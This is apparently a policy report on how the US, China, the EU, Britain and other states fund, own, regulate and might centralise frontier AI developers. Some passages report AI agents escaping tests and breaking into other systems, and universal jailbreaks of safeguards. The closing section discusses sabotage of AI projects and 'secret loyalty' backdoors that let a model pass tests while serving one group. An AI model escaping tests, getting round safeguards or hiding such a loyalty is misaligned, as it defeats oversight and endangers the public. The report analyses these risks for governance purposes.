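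The mission's early output was mostly groundwork. Besides the agreements, the department published a list of 26 scientific challenges in February 2026. The order required the department to demonstrate the system on at least one of them within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. The larger aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That will be hard to check, because counts of papers and patents are a poor measure of whether the discoveries matter.

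The government's dependence on its partners could also cause trouble. Anthropic joined in December, ten weeks before Trump banned its technology across the government. A research programme built around one company's model could have lost months of work.

### Federal land and power

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River. Several have a history of nuclear work, so they have large secure grounds and connections to the power grid. Developers would lease the land and would pay for and own the buildings. An executive order that month also directed agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supplies.

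The government's rent is small compared with the cost of the chips on the leased sites. Computing time could be worth more to the government than the rent if the leases reserve some for the laboratories.

Leasing federal sites to AI developers can also give the government some influence over them. In January 2025 President Biden ordered that developers using federal sites help assess the security risks of the models they trained there. President Trump revoked that order in July. A future administration could put similar terms into new leases, and a developer that needed the site would have a reason to accept them. However, developers could avoid the terms by building on private land.

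Federal support for AI through electricity is less direct. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy. The government gets its money back with interest and the grid gets more power, but the loan gives officials no influence over Microsoft's models.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

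Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In the version under discussion in June 2026, firms would voluntarily give up shares, and the proceeds might go to American households. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not in such talks.

Trump endorsed the general idea on 5 June but gave no percentage. He told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and wanted other leading developers to contribute the same. The shares would go into a body modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Ziady (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks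 to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that the plan might need an act of Congress. No deal has been announced.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI developers, payable in shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). According to NOTUS, this would effectively bring the companies under federal control. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also wants the public to receive up to half the shares. Congress has not passed Sanders's bill.

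In late November Trump suggested that the government might take a stake in Nvidia, though he joked that it could face an insider-trading case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia doesn't need the help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Days earlier, Nvidia's board had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after hearing from senior US officials, so the government had influence without owning shares, as it had with Intel.

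A company that can raise tens of billions of dollars on the stock market has little need to trade shares for a government grant. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, about nine times the government's investment in Intel. A listed company's directors would also have to justify to outside investors any gift of shares to the government, and those investors could sue, as Paisner did. However, a listing also gives the shares a market price, and a public fund could buy some.

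In October, Anthropic proposed sharing wealth by putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, if shareholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a set baseline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge*. The company would own the fund, so the government would have no claim on it, though the public might receive money.

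### What would a 5% stake yield?

Suppose OpenAI gives a public fund a non-voting stake of 5% of its shares. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in March 2026, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. OpenAI could create the stake by issuing one new share for every 19 that exist, which would reduce each current owner's percentage by a twentieth.

If the fund sold everything at that price, it could make a single payment of $125 to each of about 342 million Americans. If it instead sold 4% of its holding each year, it would have $1.7 billion annually, or about $5 per person. The federal government spends $1.7 billion in roughly two hours. The fund would receive no dividends while OpenAI makes losses. If OpenAI later earned $40 billion a year and paid half to shareholders, the fund would receive $1 billion a year.

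The stake would give the government no control over which models OpenAI releases. Managers decide on releases and answer to the board. Ordinary shareholders influence managers mainly by electing directors, which holders of non-voting shares cannot do. Even with voting shares, a 5% holder would have only one vote in twenty. By contrast, the Commerce Department used a letter to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

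| Arrangement | Return | Service | Say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel shares | Large on paper | Military chips, but weaker promises on factories | Almost none |
| MP Materials | Shares and part of any high prices | Supply of magnets | Contract terms |
| U.S. Steel golden share | Little or none | None | Veto over some decisions |
| Cut of chip sales to China | Cash | None | Nothing beyond the licence |
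| Genesis Mission | None directly | Research and computing | Choice of research challenges |
| Federal land | Rent | Computing, if the lease reserves it | Lease terms |
| 5% non-voting stake (proposed) | Modest | None | None |
| Sanders's 50% tax (proposed) | Large | None | Effective control |

### Owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates can lose money by regulating it. If officials delayed an OpenAI model and this lowered the company's value by 2%, a 5% public stake would lose $852 million. Restricting a competitor's model might raise the stake's value. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told NOTUS that this financial interest could make the government less willing to enforce safety rules.

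One reply is that the government already profits when companies do, through corporate tax, and few people think this makes regulation impossible. The government collects $21 of every $100 in taxable profit. A 5% stake adds a claim on $3.95 of the remaining $79, which raises its total interest from 21% to about 25%.

But the tax applies to every company, so the Treasury has little reason to care which one wins a customer. A stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favour OpenAI. OpenAI's plan for all the leading developers to contribute shares would reduce favouritism among them, but a new competitor outside the fund would still be at a disadvantage. Politicians also boast about share prices, as Trump has with Intel, but rarely about tax receipts.

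Kalash proposes stronger safeguards. A separate fund would hold the shares, not the department that regulates or buys from the company. The fund's managers would have a purely financial duty and few or no votes, and the company would get no protection from competition law or safety rules. The Intel deal lacks the first safeguard, because the shares went to the Commerce Department, which also issues export licences and tests AI models. A stake in Nvidia would make the problem worse, since Commerce decides which Nvidia chips may go to China.

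Government ownership could also make a rescue more likely if a developer runs short of money. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If its sales fell short of expectations, a government that held its shares would face pressure to protect their value. Kalash wants the terms to rule out an automatic rescue, but a later Congress could reverse that.

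If the government only wants to share the profits, a tax does this with fewer conflicts than owning shares. The R Street Institute prefers broad taxes to public ownership. CTV News reports that Anthropic has suggested paying Americans a "digital dividend" from taxes on the AI sector. Shares, however, gain value as soon as investors expect profits, while a company that makes losses may pay no profit tax for years.

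### Would foreign customers leave?

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, thinks government stakes in AI companies would ruin trust in American AI abroad. He compares the effect to Americans' suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Simon Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, expects some European firms and governments to prefer a domestic supplier such as France's Mistral.

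But Koser was talking about AI becoming a matter of national security, and he made the remark before Trump spoke about ownership. His concern doesn't depend on shares, because a foreign customer mainly needs to know whether Washington can read its data or cut off its access. US courts can already order American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Commerce cut off Fable 5's foreign users without owning a share of Anthropic. A passive 5% stake would give the government no new legal power to do either.

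Intel's results are some evidence that a government stake need not drive customers away. Its revenue rose 21% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, with the US government as its largest shareholder, and it blamed its weak forecast on a slowdown in personal computers. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because a bank that uses an American AI model often sends the developer its private documents, which buying an Intel processor doesn't require. The bank therefore has more reason to care who owns the company.

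## How do China, Europe and other states direct frontier AI?

China's government steers its AI developers, most of which are privately owned, through permits, state customers, and limits on travel and exports. The European Union sets rules for every developer that sells there, including the leading American ones. Britain tests models with the developers' agreement. India and the Gulf states mainly contribute computing power and money.

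### Registration in China

Companies must file generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering them to the Chinese public. This covers most chatbots. By 28 February 2026 companies had filed 796 services and registered 481 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert. They file the algorithm with the central regulator and, separately, the service with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

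Under a 2024 technical standard for the test, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. These range from subversion to discrimination, so the test mainly covers political and social content rather than hacking or biological weapons. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

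Filing usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. The system does not cover military research, overseas operations or companies' internal use of AI, so a developer can use a powerful model in its own research without registering it.

### State customers, chips and shares

Chinese officials also direct AI through plans and purchases. The Cairo Review describes how the agency in charge of the largest state companies pushes them to invest in computing and support open models. Under the current five-year plan, the government is to buy computing services and evaluate models. State firms are also important customers. In February 2025, all three state telecoms operators began offering DeepSeek's models, within weeks of the launch that made the company famous.

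Shanghai and other cities give small AI firms vouchers towards the cost of computing time. The central government influences which chips the firms use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. President Trump has claimed that Beijing broadly refuses to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump had approved the H200 sales and may have wanted someone to blame for their slow start, but his claim is consistent with the Reuters report. Chinese chipmakers now have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to an IDC figure in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

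This policy helps chipmakers such as Huawei but probably holds back AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok 3 in early 2025.

The state also holds small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state investor took 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for its Chinese news and video apps, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2023 a fund tied to the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba media unit. These shares resemble the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, but their main purpose is to control media content. They are less obviously useful for controlling how a laboratory trains its models. Local governments have made more ordinary investments, such as in the developer Zhipu (now Z.ai).

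### Limits on people, takeovers and exports

Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials select people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September 2026 the government reportedly extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays. New exit regulations, which had taken effect on 15 September, let officials restrict travel by anyone who might endanger the security of China's industry or technology, according to 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*.

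Moving abroad does not necessarily free a company from Chinese government control. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, had relocated from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale, reportedly barring two of the founders from leaving China in the meantime, and made Meta undo it. Beijing then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms.

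On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any of three conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights);
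- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the restriction concerns models trained on "important data", a broad category of information that might harm security or the economy if leaked.

No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the first threshold, but four exceed the second. The results differ because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text. Training takes roughly 6 × (parameters in use) × (pieces of text) operations. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the first threshold.

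The draft would ban some exports outright, including high-performance agents for defence and core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). But customers abroad could use a restricted model through a website or app, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source development, which would let exports go ahead once firms register them (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*).

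The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Registration, however, took effect immediately. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

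### Does Beijing steer its developers or own them in all but name?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little reason to seize an AI developer because it already has many ways to influence one and a takeover could drive away the engineers. It expects that officials would consider harder measures if an indispensable firm resisted guidance, after a serious accident, or in a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, they would probably start with tighter licensing and compulsory access. Beijing's treatment of Ant Group, a payments company, supports the view that it can control a firm without owning it. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant's share sale, worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin, and then made the company restructure.

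People who regard Chinese firms as instruments of the state can cite the same events as evidence. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support national intelligence work, and a company has little hope of refusing. No Chinese developer could expect to challenge the army in court as Anthropic could challenge the US Department of War.

The firms still make many of their own decisions, including which models to build and what to charge. ChinaTalk calls the industry a free-for-all, not a central plan. The firms may also do things the government dislikes. In September the internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). "Steering" is therefore the better description of normal times. In a war or a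 serious dispute, the state could probably get whatever it wanted from a developer, except that it couldn't make the engineers work willingly.

### Military links

The evidence on military links is mixed. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

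A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets, which Alibaba denied. The US government has not published the evidence behind either claim.

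The procurement records are weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a contractor can build its model into a military system without the company's help or knowledge. The evidence about the industry as a whole is firmer. In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 Chinese military contract awards related to AI and found that many of the suppliers were private firms with no declared state ownership, though most of those firms do not train frontier models. The Chinese military clearly buys from private AI companies and uses openly published models. A close partnership with the leading laboratories is plausible, but public evidence doesn't establish it.

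### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its model, follow a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Stricter duties cover models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations could do so. Developers of these models must test for dangers such as hacking and loss of control, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese models would fall under the stricter duties if sold in Europe, even though they are below Beijing's computing threshold.

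The Commission's AI Office can go through several steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are not enough, it evaluates the model itself.
3. It demands corrections, and the Commission can restrict the model or remove it from the market.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

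A developer with €40 billion in sales could therefore be fined €1.2 billion. The maximum for a developer with less than €500 million in sales is €15 million.

Developers don't need permission to release a model in the EU, so the Commission has less say before release than China's regulator does. After release, it has clearer powers than US officials do, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The unit evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

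### How the EU has used them

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, and which of these incidents had affected Europe. Both companies had filed reports, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know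 what their own agents were doing.

The companies might also dispute whether the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). A Commission official argued that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That is a sensible aim, since a break-in harms its victim whether or not the model has been released. But the exception for real-world tests seems to cover only planned tests, so a court might not accept the Commission's reading.

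By late November the known measures were all requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to use its remaining powers and build the capacity to check developers' claims. Using those powers could provoke political retaliation. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

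### Publicly funded computing in Europe

The EU is also paying for computers. By late 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", where startups and researchers can use public supercomputers. It plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The €20 billion is about 3% of what the four big American technology firms are spending in 2026.

If each chip has a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of it, one gigafactory could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is close to the estimated total used to train Grok 3, and newer chips would perform more. Europe could therefore train a serious model, but probably not one that leads the field. Public ownership would let officials decide who gets computing time, but it would give them no say over models that developers train elsewhere.

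### Britain's voluntary access

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, although no British law requires developers to cooperate. It began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when leading developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of these developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release.

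Access has since improved, partly because the institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, experienced researchers and links to Britain's intelligence agencies, and offers developers free expert testing. Developers sometimes give it versions of their models without the usual safeguards, or details of how the safeguards work.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system they examined. But finding one was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

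Like CAISI, its US counterpart, the institute cannot order a repair or delay a launch. It also depends on developers to show it their strongest models, so a company could hide a model by not offering it for testing.

The British government has signed separate agreements with developers. In July 2025, OpenAI agreed to explore investment in data centres, find uses for AI in public services and share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. That December, Google DeepMind agreed to set up an automated materials laboratory and give British scientists priority access to some research tools. Neither agreement is legally binding, and OpenAI's commitment to explore investment does not require it to invest.

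Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, makes the final decisions about its models. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Since 2022, a British law has let ministers block or undo takeovers in AI and 16 other sensitive sectors, so a similar sale today would need their approval.

### India and the Gulf states

India is building up its own AI developers by giving them publicly funded computing power. In 2025 its government chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, similar to the largest Chinese training runs. The government might take a small stake in Sarvam in return, according to reports cited by Kalash.

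The Gulf states have money and cheap energy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, while Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns its own AI company, Humain. These investments bring profits and data centres but little control over American models. The United States often has influence over the Gulf states instead, because they need American chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to win American partners, and it needs US government approval to import American chips.

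### What can a state without a frontier developer direct?

A state can regulate how people use AI within its borders even if it has no frontier developer. Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and the company added privacy controls to restore service. A state without a frontier developer can also set terms for government purchases, land and electricity. Developers are more willing to comply when the market is large, and may leave a small one if complying would cost them more than leaving.

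Some states control equipment that AI developers depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands restricts where ASML can sell the machines. These restrictions give the Dutch government some influence over who can train a frontier model, although the United States pressed it hard to introduce them.

But such a state cannot choose when a foreign developer releases a model, protect the model's weights or guarantee continued access. The US restriction on Fable 5, for example, cut off customers in allied countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Openly published weights solve the access problem because a government can run its own copy, but it cannot recall other copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

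The table compares who holds each right over the leading models that developers build or sell in each place.

| Right | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | India and Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Private | Mostly private, with state funds and orders | Mostly private, with public computing centres | Mostly private; state pays for testing | Public computing in India, sovereign funds in the Gulf |
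| Ownership | Private | Mostly private, some small state stakes | Private | Private, often foreign | Private in India, partly state in the Gulf |
| Operation | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Security | Firm, with government advice | Firm, under state rules on data, travel and exports | Firm, under the AI Act | Firm, with advice from the institute | Firm, under US conditions on imported chips |
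| Use | Law and contracts, contested with the military | State limits content and sensitive uses | Law bans or regulates some uses | General law and contracts | Local law and suppliers' terms |
| Release | Firm, though officials have restricted it | State permits public launches and registers some exports | Firm; Commission can restrict afterwards | Firm | Firm; foreign governments can restrict imported models |

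## Should one government-led project replace competing firms?

On present evidence, a single government-led project probably should not replace competing firms. It could halt its work more easily than a group of rivals, and it might guard its models better. But the government could get much of the same benefit by supervising several firms closely, and a single project would give a few people unusual power. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, so the arguments depend heavily on guesses about how officials, researchers and China would behave.

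### The main positions

The best-known forecast of a state-run project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the firms might stay private and work with the government as Boeing does with the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also thinks a government project is the only sane way to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

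In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a Manhattan-style AI programme first among its 32 recommendations to Congress, MeriTalk reported. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion, quotes the commission's request for "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission also wanted AI supplies to have the top DX priority rating. Under this proposal the government would pay firms and put their orders first, a much smaller role than the Army had when it owned the atomic plants. Critics said the commission gave little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

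*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns against a bid for dominance. Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running a company that supplies training data. They argue that rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to give one state a lasting monopoly on superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

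Other analysts expect soft nationalisation. They think a full takeover is unlikely because AI research is closely tied to the other operations of companies such as Google and Meta, whose owners would fight in court and in Congress. Officials also have less drastic options. They can demand reports from a developer, post permanent staff there, require approval for large training runs or take seats on the developer's board, and take ownership only if all these measures fail.

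Events in 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The government cut off one model, arranged tests of others and excluded a supplier, while the firms stayed private. But his deadline has not passed, and a serious accident or theft could change minds quickly. He compares such a shift to March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions within weeks.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute took a more absolute position in 2026. He rejects both government ownership and softer "partnerships" because he thinks they lead officials to protect the firms they know. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn found that the board served the interests of the existing airlines, so he helped to abolish it. Thierer also fears that officials with a stake in a model would press its developer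 to change what it tells people about politics.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. Neither that Act nor the Constitution allows seizure without payment, so his plan would need far more than a presidential order. His argument about sovereignty is stronger, because voters cannot remove the few executives who now make these decisions. But he also objects to AI becoming embedded in the security state, and nationalisation could easily give security agencies control of it.

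Some people in the industry are sympathetic to public control. According to Futurism, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in early 2026 that it "might be better" if the government built AGI, though he thought that was unlikely to happen.

Rising costs could also lead developers to merge without a government decision. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that costs alone would leave only one project. If AGI earned $3 trillion and cost $1 trillion to train, three projects could each train their own and split the revenue without losing money.

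### Would one project slow the race?

Merging American developers into one project would end most of the racing between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict.

Forethought explains how speeding up AI development now could let the United States slow down later. A country that pools its chips reaches each level of AI capability sooner. If it has a larger lead when AI becomes dangerous, it can use some of that time for safety work.

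Suppose American firms would reach some dangerous level of capability in January 2029 and Chinese firms in January 2030. If pooling chips brought the American date forward by six months, the American lead would grow from 12 months to 18. But if China then pooled its own chips and brought its date forward by a year, the lead would shrink to six months.

The argument therefore depends on China gaining less than the United States. That is plausible, because Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips to pool. But Forethought expects a merger to make China speed up and perhaps blockade Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, to slow the United States down. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also offset some of the time saved by pooling.

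Sabotage is another possible response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of it, from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. A rival might tolerate several companies selling AI to the public but attack a secret project whose declared aim was dominance.

Supporters of a single project can answer that the threat applies to private developers too. If China believed that OpenAI was about to build superintelligence, the company's private ownership would do little to reassure it. That is right, but a single project would still be an easier target. If a saboteur had a 20% chance of disabling any one project, it would have less than a 1% chance of disabling all of three independent projects.

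Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to judge how close the other is to a breakthrough, which is hard to do from outside. Satellite images can show how many missile silos or data centres a country has, but not how good its software is, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

### Would one project protect the weights better?

Aschenbrenner considers security almost enough on its own to justify a government project. He thinks no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. His project would subject researchers to extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and limit their freedom to leave.

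Here the same 20% figure supports a merger. A thief needs to succeed only once, so if each of three developers has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 49%, compared with 20% for a single project with the same defences. A merger would lose that advantage if the larger prize drew enough extra effort from attackers to raise the risk to 50%.

Forethought notes that some weak points, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects, while others, such as staff and buildings, increase with total size. A very large project could therefore have more weak points than several smaller ones combined.

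*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Outsiders have no good way to check this, but if it is true, a single project that took in staff from all of them would also take in their spies, unless vetting caught them first.

The best objection is that the government could provide the same protection to several firms, or require it of them, as it already does with defence contractors. Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that there are too few specialists to protect every site against the best attackers. That may be true for a while, but it is about as good a reason to have two or three well-guarded developers as to have one.

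Forethought argues that a merger would probably do more to prevent theft by criminals and smaller states than theft by China. Criminals and smaller states might no longer be able to steal a model at all, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive to do so.

### Would one project be more careful?

Commercial developers have reason to hurry because the first to release a better model can win customers. Aschenbrenner worries that at least one of them would skip safety work during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a situation that changed every week.

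His argument assumes that competition for customers is the main reason people cut corners, but governments also have deadlines to meet and reputations to protect. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Manhattan Project also continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for starting it. A project founded to beat China might be just as hard to stop.

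Competition can also encourage firms to be careful. Forethought points out that rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. These pressures work best on faults that customers can see, and much less well on dangers that appear only inside a laboratory, before anyone sells the model.

With a single project, the government could clearly stop development with one order, whereas rival firms would need an agreement that antitrust law might forbid. A public body could give the government some of that ability without a merger if a law required firms to get its approval before training a much more capable model. Aschenbrenner would object that such a body could not keep up. But he also admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent, and officials who are too slow to approve a training run may also be too slow to manage one.

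Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to merge the developers but sets out how a project could make itself stop. Technical staff would report on dangerous abilities at three kinds of moment:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
- whenever the project's effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more chips) grew by a set multiple;
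- whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up beforehand.

The number of reports depends heavily on how much effective computing power must grow before a new one is due. OpenAI's safety framework then called for new tests after each doubling, and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. If effective computing power grew 64-fold, the first rule would trigger six reports and the second only two.

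Urgent warnings would go directly to the most senior decision-makers. Hastings-Woodhouse models this on CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to show that continuing was safe, rather than continue until someone proved it was dangerous.

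### Could a few people misuse it?

Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, the head of a private company could use it to overthrow the government. He would rather trust courts, elections and a military that refuses illegal orders, because these have restrained American governments for centuries. OpenAI's board, by contrast, fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within a week.

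However, those restraints depend on people. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police officers, prosecutors and guards, and would fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, nobody would be left to refuse. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive staging a coup would not need employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president or general in charge of a government project.

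Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup easier. No rival would have a similarly strong AI to use against it. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best model, so the public would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the White House than any of several firms could, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

Another danger is a secret loyalty, where someone trains an AI to behave normally in tests but to serve one person or group when it matters. Outside experts might find the fault, but a monopoly would employ most of the people able to look for it.

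Both Hastings-Woodhouse and Forethought propose safeguards, and each has a weak point.

| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ignore staff who object | A dissent channel in which a representative speaks for an anonymous objector, with legal protection for whistleblowers | AI may have replaced most of the staff |
| Leaders go ahead despite the risk | A board of technical experts with power from Congress to refuse a training run | Whoever appoints the board can choose compliant members |
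| Someone builds in a secret loyalty | Strict checks on how the project trains its models | Inspectors need full access and rare skills |
| The project keeps the best AI for itself | A duty to let private companies adapt and sell models almost as good | Officials could suspend the duty in an emergency |

Aschenbrenner would add Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials, because Congress knew so little about the atomic bomb. Confirmation would help at the start, but senators cannot easily remove an official who already controls the most powerful AI.

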